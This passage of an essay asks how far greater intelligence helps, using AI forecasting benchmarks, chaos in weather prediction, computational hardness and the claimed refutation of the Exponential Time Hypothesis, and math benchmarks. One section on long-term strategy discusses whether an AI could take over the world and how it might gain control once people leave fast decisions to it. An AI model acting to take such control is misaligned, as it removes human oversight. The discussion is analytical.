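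Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that this is parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

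Another objection is that a system can score well by copying market prices. Both humans and AI systems could see a recent price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market. Cassi scored 5.7 points higher than a copier would, and the superforecasters 4.7 points higher. But none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market after a correction for testing them all at once. Half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room to improve on the market.

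Metaculus runs a comparison closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It selects "Pro" forecasters for their track records. In spring 2026, ten of them had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares their combined forecasts on 99 questions with those of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' margin is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened.

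| Tournament | Bots' average margin per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The margin is −20 if the humans give 55% to the actual outcome and the bots give 45%. A margin of −1.25 corresponds to roughly 50.6% against 50%, and could easily be luck. But nine of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

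On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring, and Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasts four months, so it does not test forecasts years ahead.

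Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far. Nobody has yet shown AI beating a good human team by a meaningful margin, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Parity isn't much evidence for a plateau, because a system that will overtake the best humans has to match them first. Metaculus (2026) projected in February, from past trends, that general-purpose models would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. Scores after that date should be far more informative than today's.

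The way AI caught up supports the reply about information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, attributes AI's main advantage to research. In half an hour, a model can do research and analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. A human forecaster could in principle do this too, but rarely has time. AI also helps human forecasters. In an experiment with 991 people, those with an AI assistant forecast 24 to 28% more accurately, so the standard set by "trained humans" may rise.

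### Chaos and the weather

Events can be unpredictable even if nothing about them is random. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to different outcomes. If the initial error is δ and the largest error a user can tolerate is Δ, the forecast remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. A hundredfold improvement adds 13.3 days. Forecasting 30 days further ahead would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. Returns to precision are therefore logarithmic, but this formula sets no final limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

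In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a stronger argument, which sets a limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the smaller ones change faster. An error in a small gust soon spoils the forecast of the gusts around it, then of the thunderstorm that contains them, and eventually of the whole weather system. More detailed measurements confine the initial error to smaller motions, but errors in smaller motions also grow faster, so each extra level of detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

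In the standard theory of turbulence, the lifetime of an eddy, or swirl of air, is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3. If errors need 24 hours to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, they need about 63% as long, or 15 hours, at the next size down, then 9.5 hours, then 6. This series has a finite sum:

24 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 65 hours.

The first three levels of detail extend the forecast by almost 49 hours, and infinitely many further levels would add only 16. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict the largest weather patterns at most a few weeks ahead, however small their errors. His conclusion depends on how energy is spread across motions of different sizes. Energy is spread differently across the atmosphere's larger motions, where each level of detail would add about the same amount of time.

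The usual estimate is that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the current errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would let us forecast up to five days further ahead, which is less than the simple formula gave.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim appear to have gone well past that limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of records. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. They conclude that skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks are possible if the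 starting conditions are accurate enough.

However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the largest reduction in error was 21%, after four days. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, on which Lorenz's argument depends. If GraphCast has the same flaw, it may keep its skill for 30 days because its simulated atmosphere is more predictable than the real one. The result is a good reason to re-examine the two-week estimate, but it does not refute Lorenz.

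Even when meteorologists can't forecast a particular day's weather, they can make other useful forecasts. They can predict El Niño months ahead because the ocean changes slowly. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall around the world. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests that some systems that look chaotic may also follow patterns too diffuse for people to state.

### Predicting how lives turn out

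Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but researchers trying to predict how a person's life will go have no such equations, so they have to look for patterns in data about other people.

The best-known test used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

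The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much with the same data. This does not show that most of a child's future is irreducibly random. The teams could learn from only about 2,000 families, very few for finding patterns among 13,000 variables, because the organisers held back the rest to test them. The survey also left out most of what happened in each home and everything after age nine. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed members of 40 of the families and concluded that both missing information and too few examples could explain the poor predictions.

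A stronger reasoner with the same data would probably face nearly the same limit as the 160 teams. It could do better with school records, medical histories or data on millions of children, but then access to these, which depends on law and consent, would matter more than intelligence.

### What extra accuracy is worth

Even where accuracy can improve, each improvement might be worth less than the last. For example, an insurer selling $1 million policies expects to pay out $100,000 per policy if it can identify clients with a 90% chance of making no claim, $10,000 if the chance is 99%, and $1,000 if it is 99.9%. Going from 90% to 99% saves $90,000 per policy, going to 99.9% saves another $9,000, and going to 99.99% would save another $900. If each step takes an equal gain in ability, the returns to ability fall tenfold each time.

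However, that example covers only one task, and greater ability makes harder tasks achievable as success on easier ones levels off. On the logistic success curve, the gain in ability that raises success on an easy task from 99% to 99.9999% also raises success on a harder task from 1% to 99%. If each success is worth $1 million, that gain adds about $10,000 to the expected value of attempting the easy task and $980,000 to that of attempting the harder one.

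Noise can limit how many tasks go from a 1% success rate to 99% as intelligence increases. No reasoner can call fair coin tosses correctly 99% of the time, and if most long-range questions about politics or markets resemble coin tosses, few tasks will ever improve that much.

But as in poker, even a small edge can be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose a gambler can bet at even money on events that they predict correctly with probability p. The stake that makes their money grow fastest in the long run is a fraction 2p − 1 of what they have. Growth per bet, measured as the average increase in the logarithm of their money, is then about

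2(p − 0.5)².

Suppose two gamblers make even-money bets, each staking the fraction of their money that maximizes long-run growth. If the first wins 52% of the time and the second 55%, their expected log growth per bet is 0.0008 and 0.005. After 1,000 bets, the first would typically have about twice the original sum and the second about 150 times. Their expected Brier scores would be 0.2496 and 0.2475, which look almost identical on a leaderboard. The value of predictions can therefore rise steeply while their measured accuracy barely improves.

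In practice, such profits depend on other people making mistakes, which limits their size. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could repeat that return, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Luck may also have helped, since he is one of the most successful traders in Kalshi's history. One trader's profit is largely another's loss, so these gains overstate the benefit to everyone else.

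Forecasts can also become more valuable by getting cheaper and faster, even if they don't become more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the company FutureSearch offers one for a few dollars in ten minutes. People could then get forecasts for decisions that wouldn't justify hiring a team.

### Long-term strategy

Whether intelligence brings power depends partly on how well a reasoner can plan years ahead. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, doubted in 2022 that AI would take over the world through superior long-term strategy. They argued that the real world is so noisy and chaotic that processing more information helps less as the time horizon lengthens. A much better reasoner might have a huge advantage over the next few moves but little over the next ten years. The Swedish chief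 executives described earlier ranked far higher in pay than in cognitive ability, which is consistent with their argument, though pay is a crude measure of strategic skill.

Barak and Edelman also expect people to have AI tools for short-term tasks, such as writing software or analysing a market. An AI with its own long-term goals would then have to beat people who have the same short-term abilities. Its only advantage over them would be in long-range planning, where Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps least.

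Evidence on AI's long-range planning is thin. A strategist needs to predict how different actions would change the outcome, but most forecasting contests only test predictions of what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which is impossible with real history. Forecasts over decades are even harder to test because researchers would have to wait decades for the results.

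The main reply to Barak and Edelman is that control can replace prediction. A driver can't predict the gusts of wind on a long journey, but stays on the road by correcting the steering after each one. In the chaotic system where errors double every two days, they grow only about 1.4 times in a day, so someone who measures and corrects the system daily can keep it on course for years without being able to forecast it a month ahead. Similarly, a strategist can acquire money, allies and information, which are useful in almost any future, and decide later how to use them.

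Chaos can even reduce the force needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with the little fuel it had left, by making small course changes that the gravity of the Earth and Moon amplified. This worked because NASA could calculate the effect of each push. If nobody can calculate the effects of a push, it still changes what happens, but nobody can use it to bring about a chosen outcome.

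Control also requires fast information and the means to act, and in a conflict the other side is correcting its course too. Barak and Edelman could add that quick correction is a short-term task, for which people would have AI tools. That answer works only if people stay in charge of the tools. If corrections have to come faster than anyone can review them, people may have to leave the decisions to the AI, and the AI could gain control without predicting better than they did.

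## Hard computation and problems with structure

A road map determines the shortest route through a hundred towns, and the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but working out either answer may take more computation than anyone has available. Unlike forecasting, these problems involve no noise or missing data, so a better reasoner can gain only by finding a method that needs less computation. For many such problems, computer scientists have good reason to doubt that an efficient method exists.

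### Checking an answer and finding one

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem can be described as a row of on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a few positions, such as switch 4 off, switch 7 on and switch 9 on, and at least one of them must hold. The task is to find a setting that obeys every rule, or to show that none exists. If no rule mentions more than three switches, computer scientists call the problem 3-SAT. Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading through the rules once, but n switches have 2^n possible settings.

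Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has evidence, such as a working setting of the switches, that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all experts think that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

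A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard because a computer can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as a 3-SAT problem. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns, is also NP-hard.

The argument for a plateau comes from the arithmetic of exponential growth. Suppose an AI chip performs 10^15 steps a second and runs for a day. The table gives the largest problem size, n, that one or more of these chips could handle at three rates of growth in the number of steps.

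| Steps needed | One chip | 1,000 chips | 10^25 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 66 | 76 | 149 |
| 1.31^n | 170 | 195 | 383 |
| n³ | 4.4 million | 44 million | 950 trillion |

If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold increase in computing adds only about ten to the largest n that can be solved, because 2^10 is about 1,000. Even an increase by a factor of 10^25, the upper bound given earlier for the whole solar system, adds only about 83.

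However, the second row is a reason not to equate intelligence with computing power. By the 2010s, the best methods for 3-SAT with a guaranteed running time needed about 1.31^n steps. With such a method, one chip could handle 170 switches, which is more than 10^25 chips could handle by trying every setting. The problem still takes exponential time, but better ideas helped more than any feasible amount of extra hardware could have.

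### Adams's argument and the replies

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses these results to argue for scepticism about superintelligence. Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory when it started in 2013, objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas hardness does. Complexity theory classifies a problem by all possible methods for solving it, including those nobody has thought of. He therefore expects hard problems to limit a superintelligence much as they limit people, and suggests that engineers could build such limits deliberately, as cryptographers do.

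The argument is most convincing when someone has chosen a problem because it is hard. A good cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys, and judging by the table, extra hardware would barely help an attacker who had to try them all. But an attacker might steal the key instead, or persuade someone to hand it over. NP-hardness alone also doesn't make a cipher safe. If P and NP differ, it implies only that some cases are hard, while a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

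Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and the generality that Adams admires makes a proof difficult. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) rejects one published attempt because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) had already answered arguments like Adams's. He points out that people rarely need an exact answer to the hardest possible case. They can accept an approximate answer, use a method that usually works, or solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two methods in the same class can differ a millionfold in speed. And an AI competing with people needs only to outperform them, since they face the same hard problems.

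Protein folding shows that the useful cases of a problem can be much easier than the worst cases. In 1998 researchers proved that, in a simplified model of proteins, finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. AlphaFold still predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. Natural selection favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, so the proteins biologists care about are very unlike the worst cases in the proof.

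The travelling salesman problem shows how good approximate answers can be. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, 2026). By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the best possible. The proof that his tour was the shortest possible was not finished until May 2004 and took the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor.

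This success counts against Adams, but it also limits what a superintelligence could add. No reasoner can shorten Helsgaun's tour, and in June 2003 the most anyone could have hoped to save was 69 units. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. If the answer is very little, hard computation is no great obstacle to AI, but little is left to gain from solving such problems better. A logistics company might benefit far more from a reasoner that questioned whether the company needed to visit all those places.

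Good approximations are not always available. If every rule mentions three different switches, tossing a coin for each switch satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the rules can be satisfied together. In October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which would establish similar limits for many other problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that a computer had checked the proof but hardly anyone had yet understood it. These limits also apply to guarantees for every case, so some methods may still do much better on typical cases.

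### Structured and random problems

Chip designers use programs called SAT solvers to check that a circuit behaves as intended. These solvers routinely handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands or even millions of on/off variables, which have far too many possible settings to try them all. Yet they can fail on problems with only a few hundred variables when the rules are chosen at random.

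The usual method, conflict-driven clause learning, picks a position for one switch and works out what the rules then require of the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and adds a new rule forbidding that combination, so one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of settings. This works well on a circuit because most of its signals follow from a few others, and the same small combinations of switch positions keep causing contradictions.

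Structure also helps if a problem nearly splits into parts. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the example of 100 switches split into two groups of 50, with no rule involving switches from both groups. Counting the settings that work takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100, about 560 trillion times fewer. Computer scientists measure how nearly a problem splits by its treewidth, which is low if the network of connections between switches resembles a tree. For n switches and a treewidth of t, the work grows roughly as n × 2^t. A million switches with a treewidth of 20 would need about 10^12 steps, or a thousandth of a second on the chip above. But many industrial problems have a high treewidth and are still easy in practice, and researchers don't fully understand why.

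Random problems lack these advantages. When rules with three switches each are chosen at random, nearly all large problems with fewer than about 4.26 rules per switch have a solution, and nearly all with more have none. The hardest cases are near this threshold. Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for random problems well above it, any proof that no solution exists must be exponentially long if it uses only the kind of deduction in standard solvers. Making guesses in a better order cannot avoid this, so a stronger reasoner would need another kind of proof.

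Sometimes another kind of method exists. Suppose each random rule says that an even number of its three switches must be on, or that an odd number must. These problems look just as tangled, and methods that flip one switch at a time get stuck on them. But each rule is an equation, and a computer can solve thousands of them in roughly n³ steps for n switches, using the elimination method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Someone who knew only how to guess and flip switches would have concluded that these problems had no exploitable structure.

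In other random problems, we know that solutions exist but nobody has an efficient way to find them. Among a million people, where each pair independently knows each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else almost certainly has about 33 members. If we build a group by repeatedly adding someone who knows everyone already in it, we get stuck at about 20. Checking every group of 33 would take about 10^161 checks. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for an efficient method that would reliably find groups larger than this by a fixed percentage as the number of people grows, and none is known.

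David Gamarnik and others have found one reason for such gaps. In many of these problems, any two very good solutions are either nearly identical or very different, so a method that improves its answer in small steps cannot cross from one cluster of solutions to another. This rules out large families of methods but not all of them, since the odd-and-even rules have similar clusters and elimination still solves them.

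Quantum computers would probably not remove the need for structure. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2008 that quantum computers can be exponentially faster only on problems with suitable structure, when speed is measured by how many times the computer reads its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in November 2026. The proof has been checked by computer but not by independent peer review.

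### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step, or do an equal amount of work.

His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells, in which a simple rule determines each row from the one before. In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, we can find the colour of any cell in the billionth row with about 30 comparisons of the binary digits of its position. In Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was white turns black if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, and a cell whose left neighbour was black turns black only if the other two were white. This small change produces a pattern that looks random down the middle, and the obvious way to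 find the billionth row is to compute every row before it.

If a process is irreducible, greater intelligence does not help predict it in detail; only faster computers do. A society of human-level minds and a superintelligence with the same hardware could predict it equally far ahead. However, irreducible detail does not prevent useful summaries. Nobody can follow every molecule in a boiler, but engineers can predict its pressure. Wolfram himself holds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, and describes science as a search for them. We therefore cannot infer from his idea how many pockets humans have missed. It is also difficult to prove that a particular process is irreducible, for the same reason that it is difficult to prove P and NP different.

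### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Six months after Adams published his essay, two AI companies claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the field's main assumptions about hardness. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers rely on it to show that other problems cannot be solved quickly.

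OpenAI announced a counterexample on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own within hours. For any fixed limit on the number of switches per rule, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions in about

2^(C n log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right.

The idea behind one version of the algorithm is a good example of reformulation. Dias and Lima explain it with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. Both rules use switch 2, so the puzzle doesn't split into separate parts. We can replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. If we then score each setting and add up the scores, the total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two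 parts with 3 solutions and 1, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle. The full algorithm does this for puzzles that hardly split, using several values of T and letting the parts exchange a little information.

Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien noted that people still have to check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still contradicts the hypothesis. He did not judge the proof itself.

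Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent examination, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that their involvement is not a certification. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have written simpler proofs. Fortnow says in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he has not verified the argument but thinks it safe to assume that the hypothesis is "toast". In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still called the algorithms "reported". The evidence against the hypothesis is therefore strong, although the examiners have not given a formal verdict.

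The algorithm has no practical effect. Dias and Lima calculate that, with C equal to 3, its guarantee would be no better than trying every setting until a puzzle had about 10^126 switches. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Szeider found that the algorithm tries every setting unless the number of switches and rules exceeds 2^131071. Fortnow says it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning.

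The theoretical effect is also narrower than the headlines suggested. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that similar speed-ups would follow for some other problems, such as finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected. But the speed-up doesn't extend to the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many switches.

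Brunner and colleagues show that most lower bounds based on the old hypothesis survive, slightly weakened, under an even older one from 1990. The 1990 hypothesis is that no method solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, where L is the length of the problem. Even if it were also false, the effect might be small. With L equal to a million and ε to 0.1, a solver would still take about 2^251,000 steps.

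The result is a reason for caution about how much Adams's argument relies on unproved assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove several such assumptions soon, including a stronger form of this hypothesis. AI systems disproved that stronger form ten years later. Belief that P and NP differ has barely changed, however. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when the same companies claimed proofs of a related conjecture in algebra.

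### What an ideal reasoner could do

Adams claims that no concept in mathematics corresponds to intelligence, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. Their measure gives a reasoner π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the reasoner can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. A reasoner scores highly if it does well in a wide range of worlds.

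Hutter had already described the reasoner with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program of length k a weight of 2^(−k). It then finds the plan with the highest weighted average reward and takes the first action. Genewein, Legg, Hutter and colleagues treat this kind of "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. They add that progress far beyond the human level would still not make a system omnipotent.

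The measure only partly answers Adams. No computer can calculate the score, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly. The score has a maximum, but nobody knows how far below it humans are.

A related result by Ray Solomonoff, who developed the underlying theory of prediction in the 1960s, is more informative about returns. Suppose an ideal learner predicts a series of yes-or-no facts that follow a fixed rule. It starts with all possible rules, weighted by length as above, and each time predicts the answer with more weight. Whenever it is wrong, it discards the rules that predicted that answer, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule, with a shortest program of K bits,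 starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and is never discarded, so the learner can make at most K mistakes, however long the series continues.

Solomonoff's own bound also covers partly random events. In the earlier formula for the Brier score, the avoidable part of the error was (f − p)², where f is the forecast and p the true chance. For an ideal learner that forecasts with the weighted average, the expected total of this term over all forecasts is at most about 0.35 × K. If a 1,000-bit program generates the true chances, that limit is about 347. A forecaster who was always off from the true chance by 0.1 would exceed it after 34,700 forecasts.

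An ideal learner therefore needs very little data if the truth has a short description. But it can need an enormous amount of computation, since there are 2^1,000 possible descriptions of 1,000 bits. In an extreme example from cryptography, a short program and a 256-bit secret number can produce a stream of digits that passes every practical test of randomness. The ideal learner would predict the stream almost perfectly after at most a few hundred or a few thousand mistakes, but the stream should look like coin tosses to any reasoner that could be built.

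So even when the truth has a short description, intelligence brings large returns only if a stronger reasoner can find that description without going through nearly all the alternatives. Isaac Newton found his laws of motion without listing every possible law, because he could use mathematics that others had developed and clues from the orbits of the planets. By contrast, when someone guesses the key to a well-designed cipher, a guess with one wrong digit looks no better than any other wrong guess.

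### How to recognise exploitable structure

One test is whether new methods keep improving results on the same hardware. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared programs from around 2001 and 2020 for NP-hard planning and scheduling problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Over that period, hardware became about 20 times faster, and better algorithms brought a further speed-up of about 50 times on typical test problems. The gain from algorithms suggests that these problems still had structure to exploit in 2001.

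Researchers can also scramble real problems and see whether they become harder. For a SAT problem from a chip, they would keep the number of switches and rules but choose at random which switches each rule involves. If a solver finishes the original in seconds but cannot finish the scrambled version in a week, it must be exploiting structure in the original, even if nobody can describe that structure.

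The corresponding test for a program that learns from examples is to try it on cases that are larger than its training examples or different in kind. A program that has found a real regularity should still work on them, while one that has only memorised answers will fail. Success on cases that closely resemble the training examples is much weaker evidence that the program has found a regularity.

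All three tests can reveal structure without showing how much a better reasoner would gain from it. To measure that gain, researchers need to know how good the best possible answer is, as they did for the Swedish tour once they had a lower bound. Eurasia Review suggests that practical systems should report such a bound with every plan. In a field where answers are proven to be within 0.01% of the best possible, no reasoner could improve them much. A large gap between the answer and the bound is ambiguous, because either may be poor.

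Repeated failure to solve a problem is weaker evidence than success. Methods that flip one switch at a time fail on the odd-and-even rules, which elimination solves easily, and it took 27 years for anyone to find a counterexample to the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A proof that a whole family of methods must fail, such as Chvátal and Szemerédi's, is better evidence of a limit, but it applies only to that family. A stronger reasoner might find a method outside it.

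## Mathematics and software, where answers can be checked

People have usually tried and failed to solve the mathematical problems that stay open for decades, and a computer can check any proof written out in full. Open problems that AI systems solve are therefore the most direct evidence of what lies just beyond human achievement. Anyone can also test a program by running it, although a program that works may not be useful.

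### FrontierMath Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of about 50 research-level problems that mathematicians had written and solved but not published. Each has an answer that a computer can check. The best model on launch day scored 6.25%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, on the forecasting site Manifold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% across two. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. LLM Reference, a site that tracks Epoch's data, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September.

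The early and late scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 in June 2026 with 43 problems. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, so access doesn't seem to explain its score.

More attempts by the same model did not substitute for a better model. Repeated attempts, like identical copies, tend to fail on the same problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an analyst ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. The share of problems it solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. All the models of the time had together solved 57%, and the analyst guessed that they would stay below 70% however many times they were run.

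However, people had already solved every Tier 4 problem. A perfect score would show that a model matches specialists in many fields at once, but not that it can do anything none of them could.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Company announcements about open problems are hard to use as evidence. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, but GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. Even when such claims are right, nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because companies rarely announce failures.

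*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were open in August 2026. He chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

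For each conjecture, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, the proof-checking language. It had one attempt, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access or human help, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A full run of Astra cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All of its attempts together cost over $220,000.

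| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
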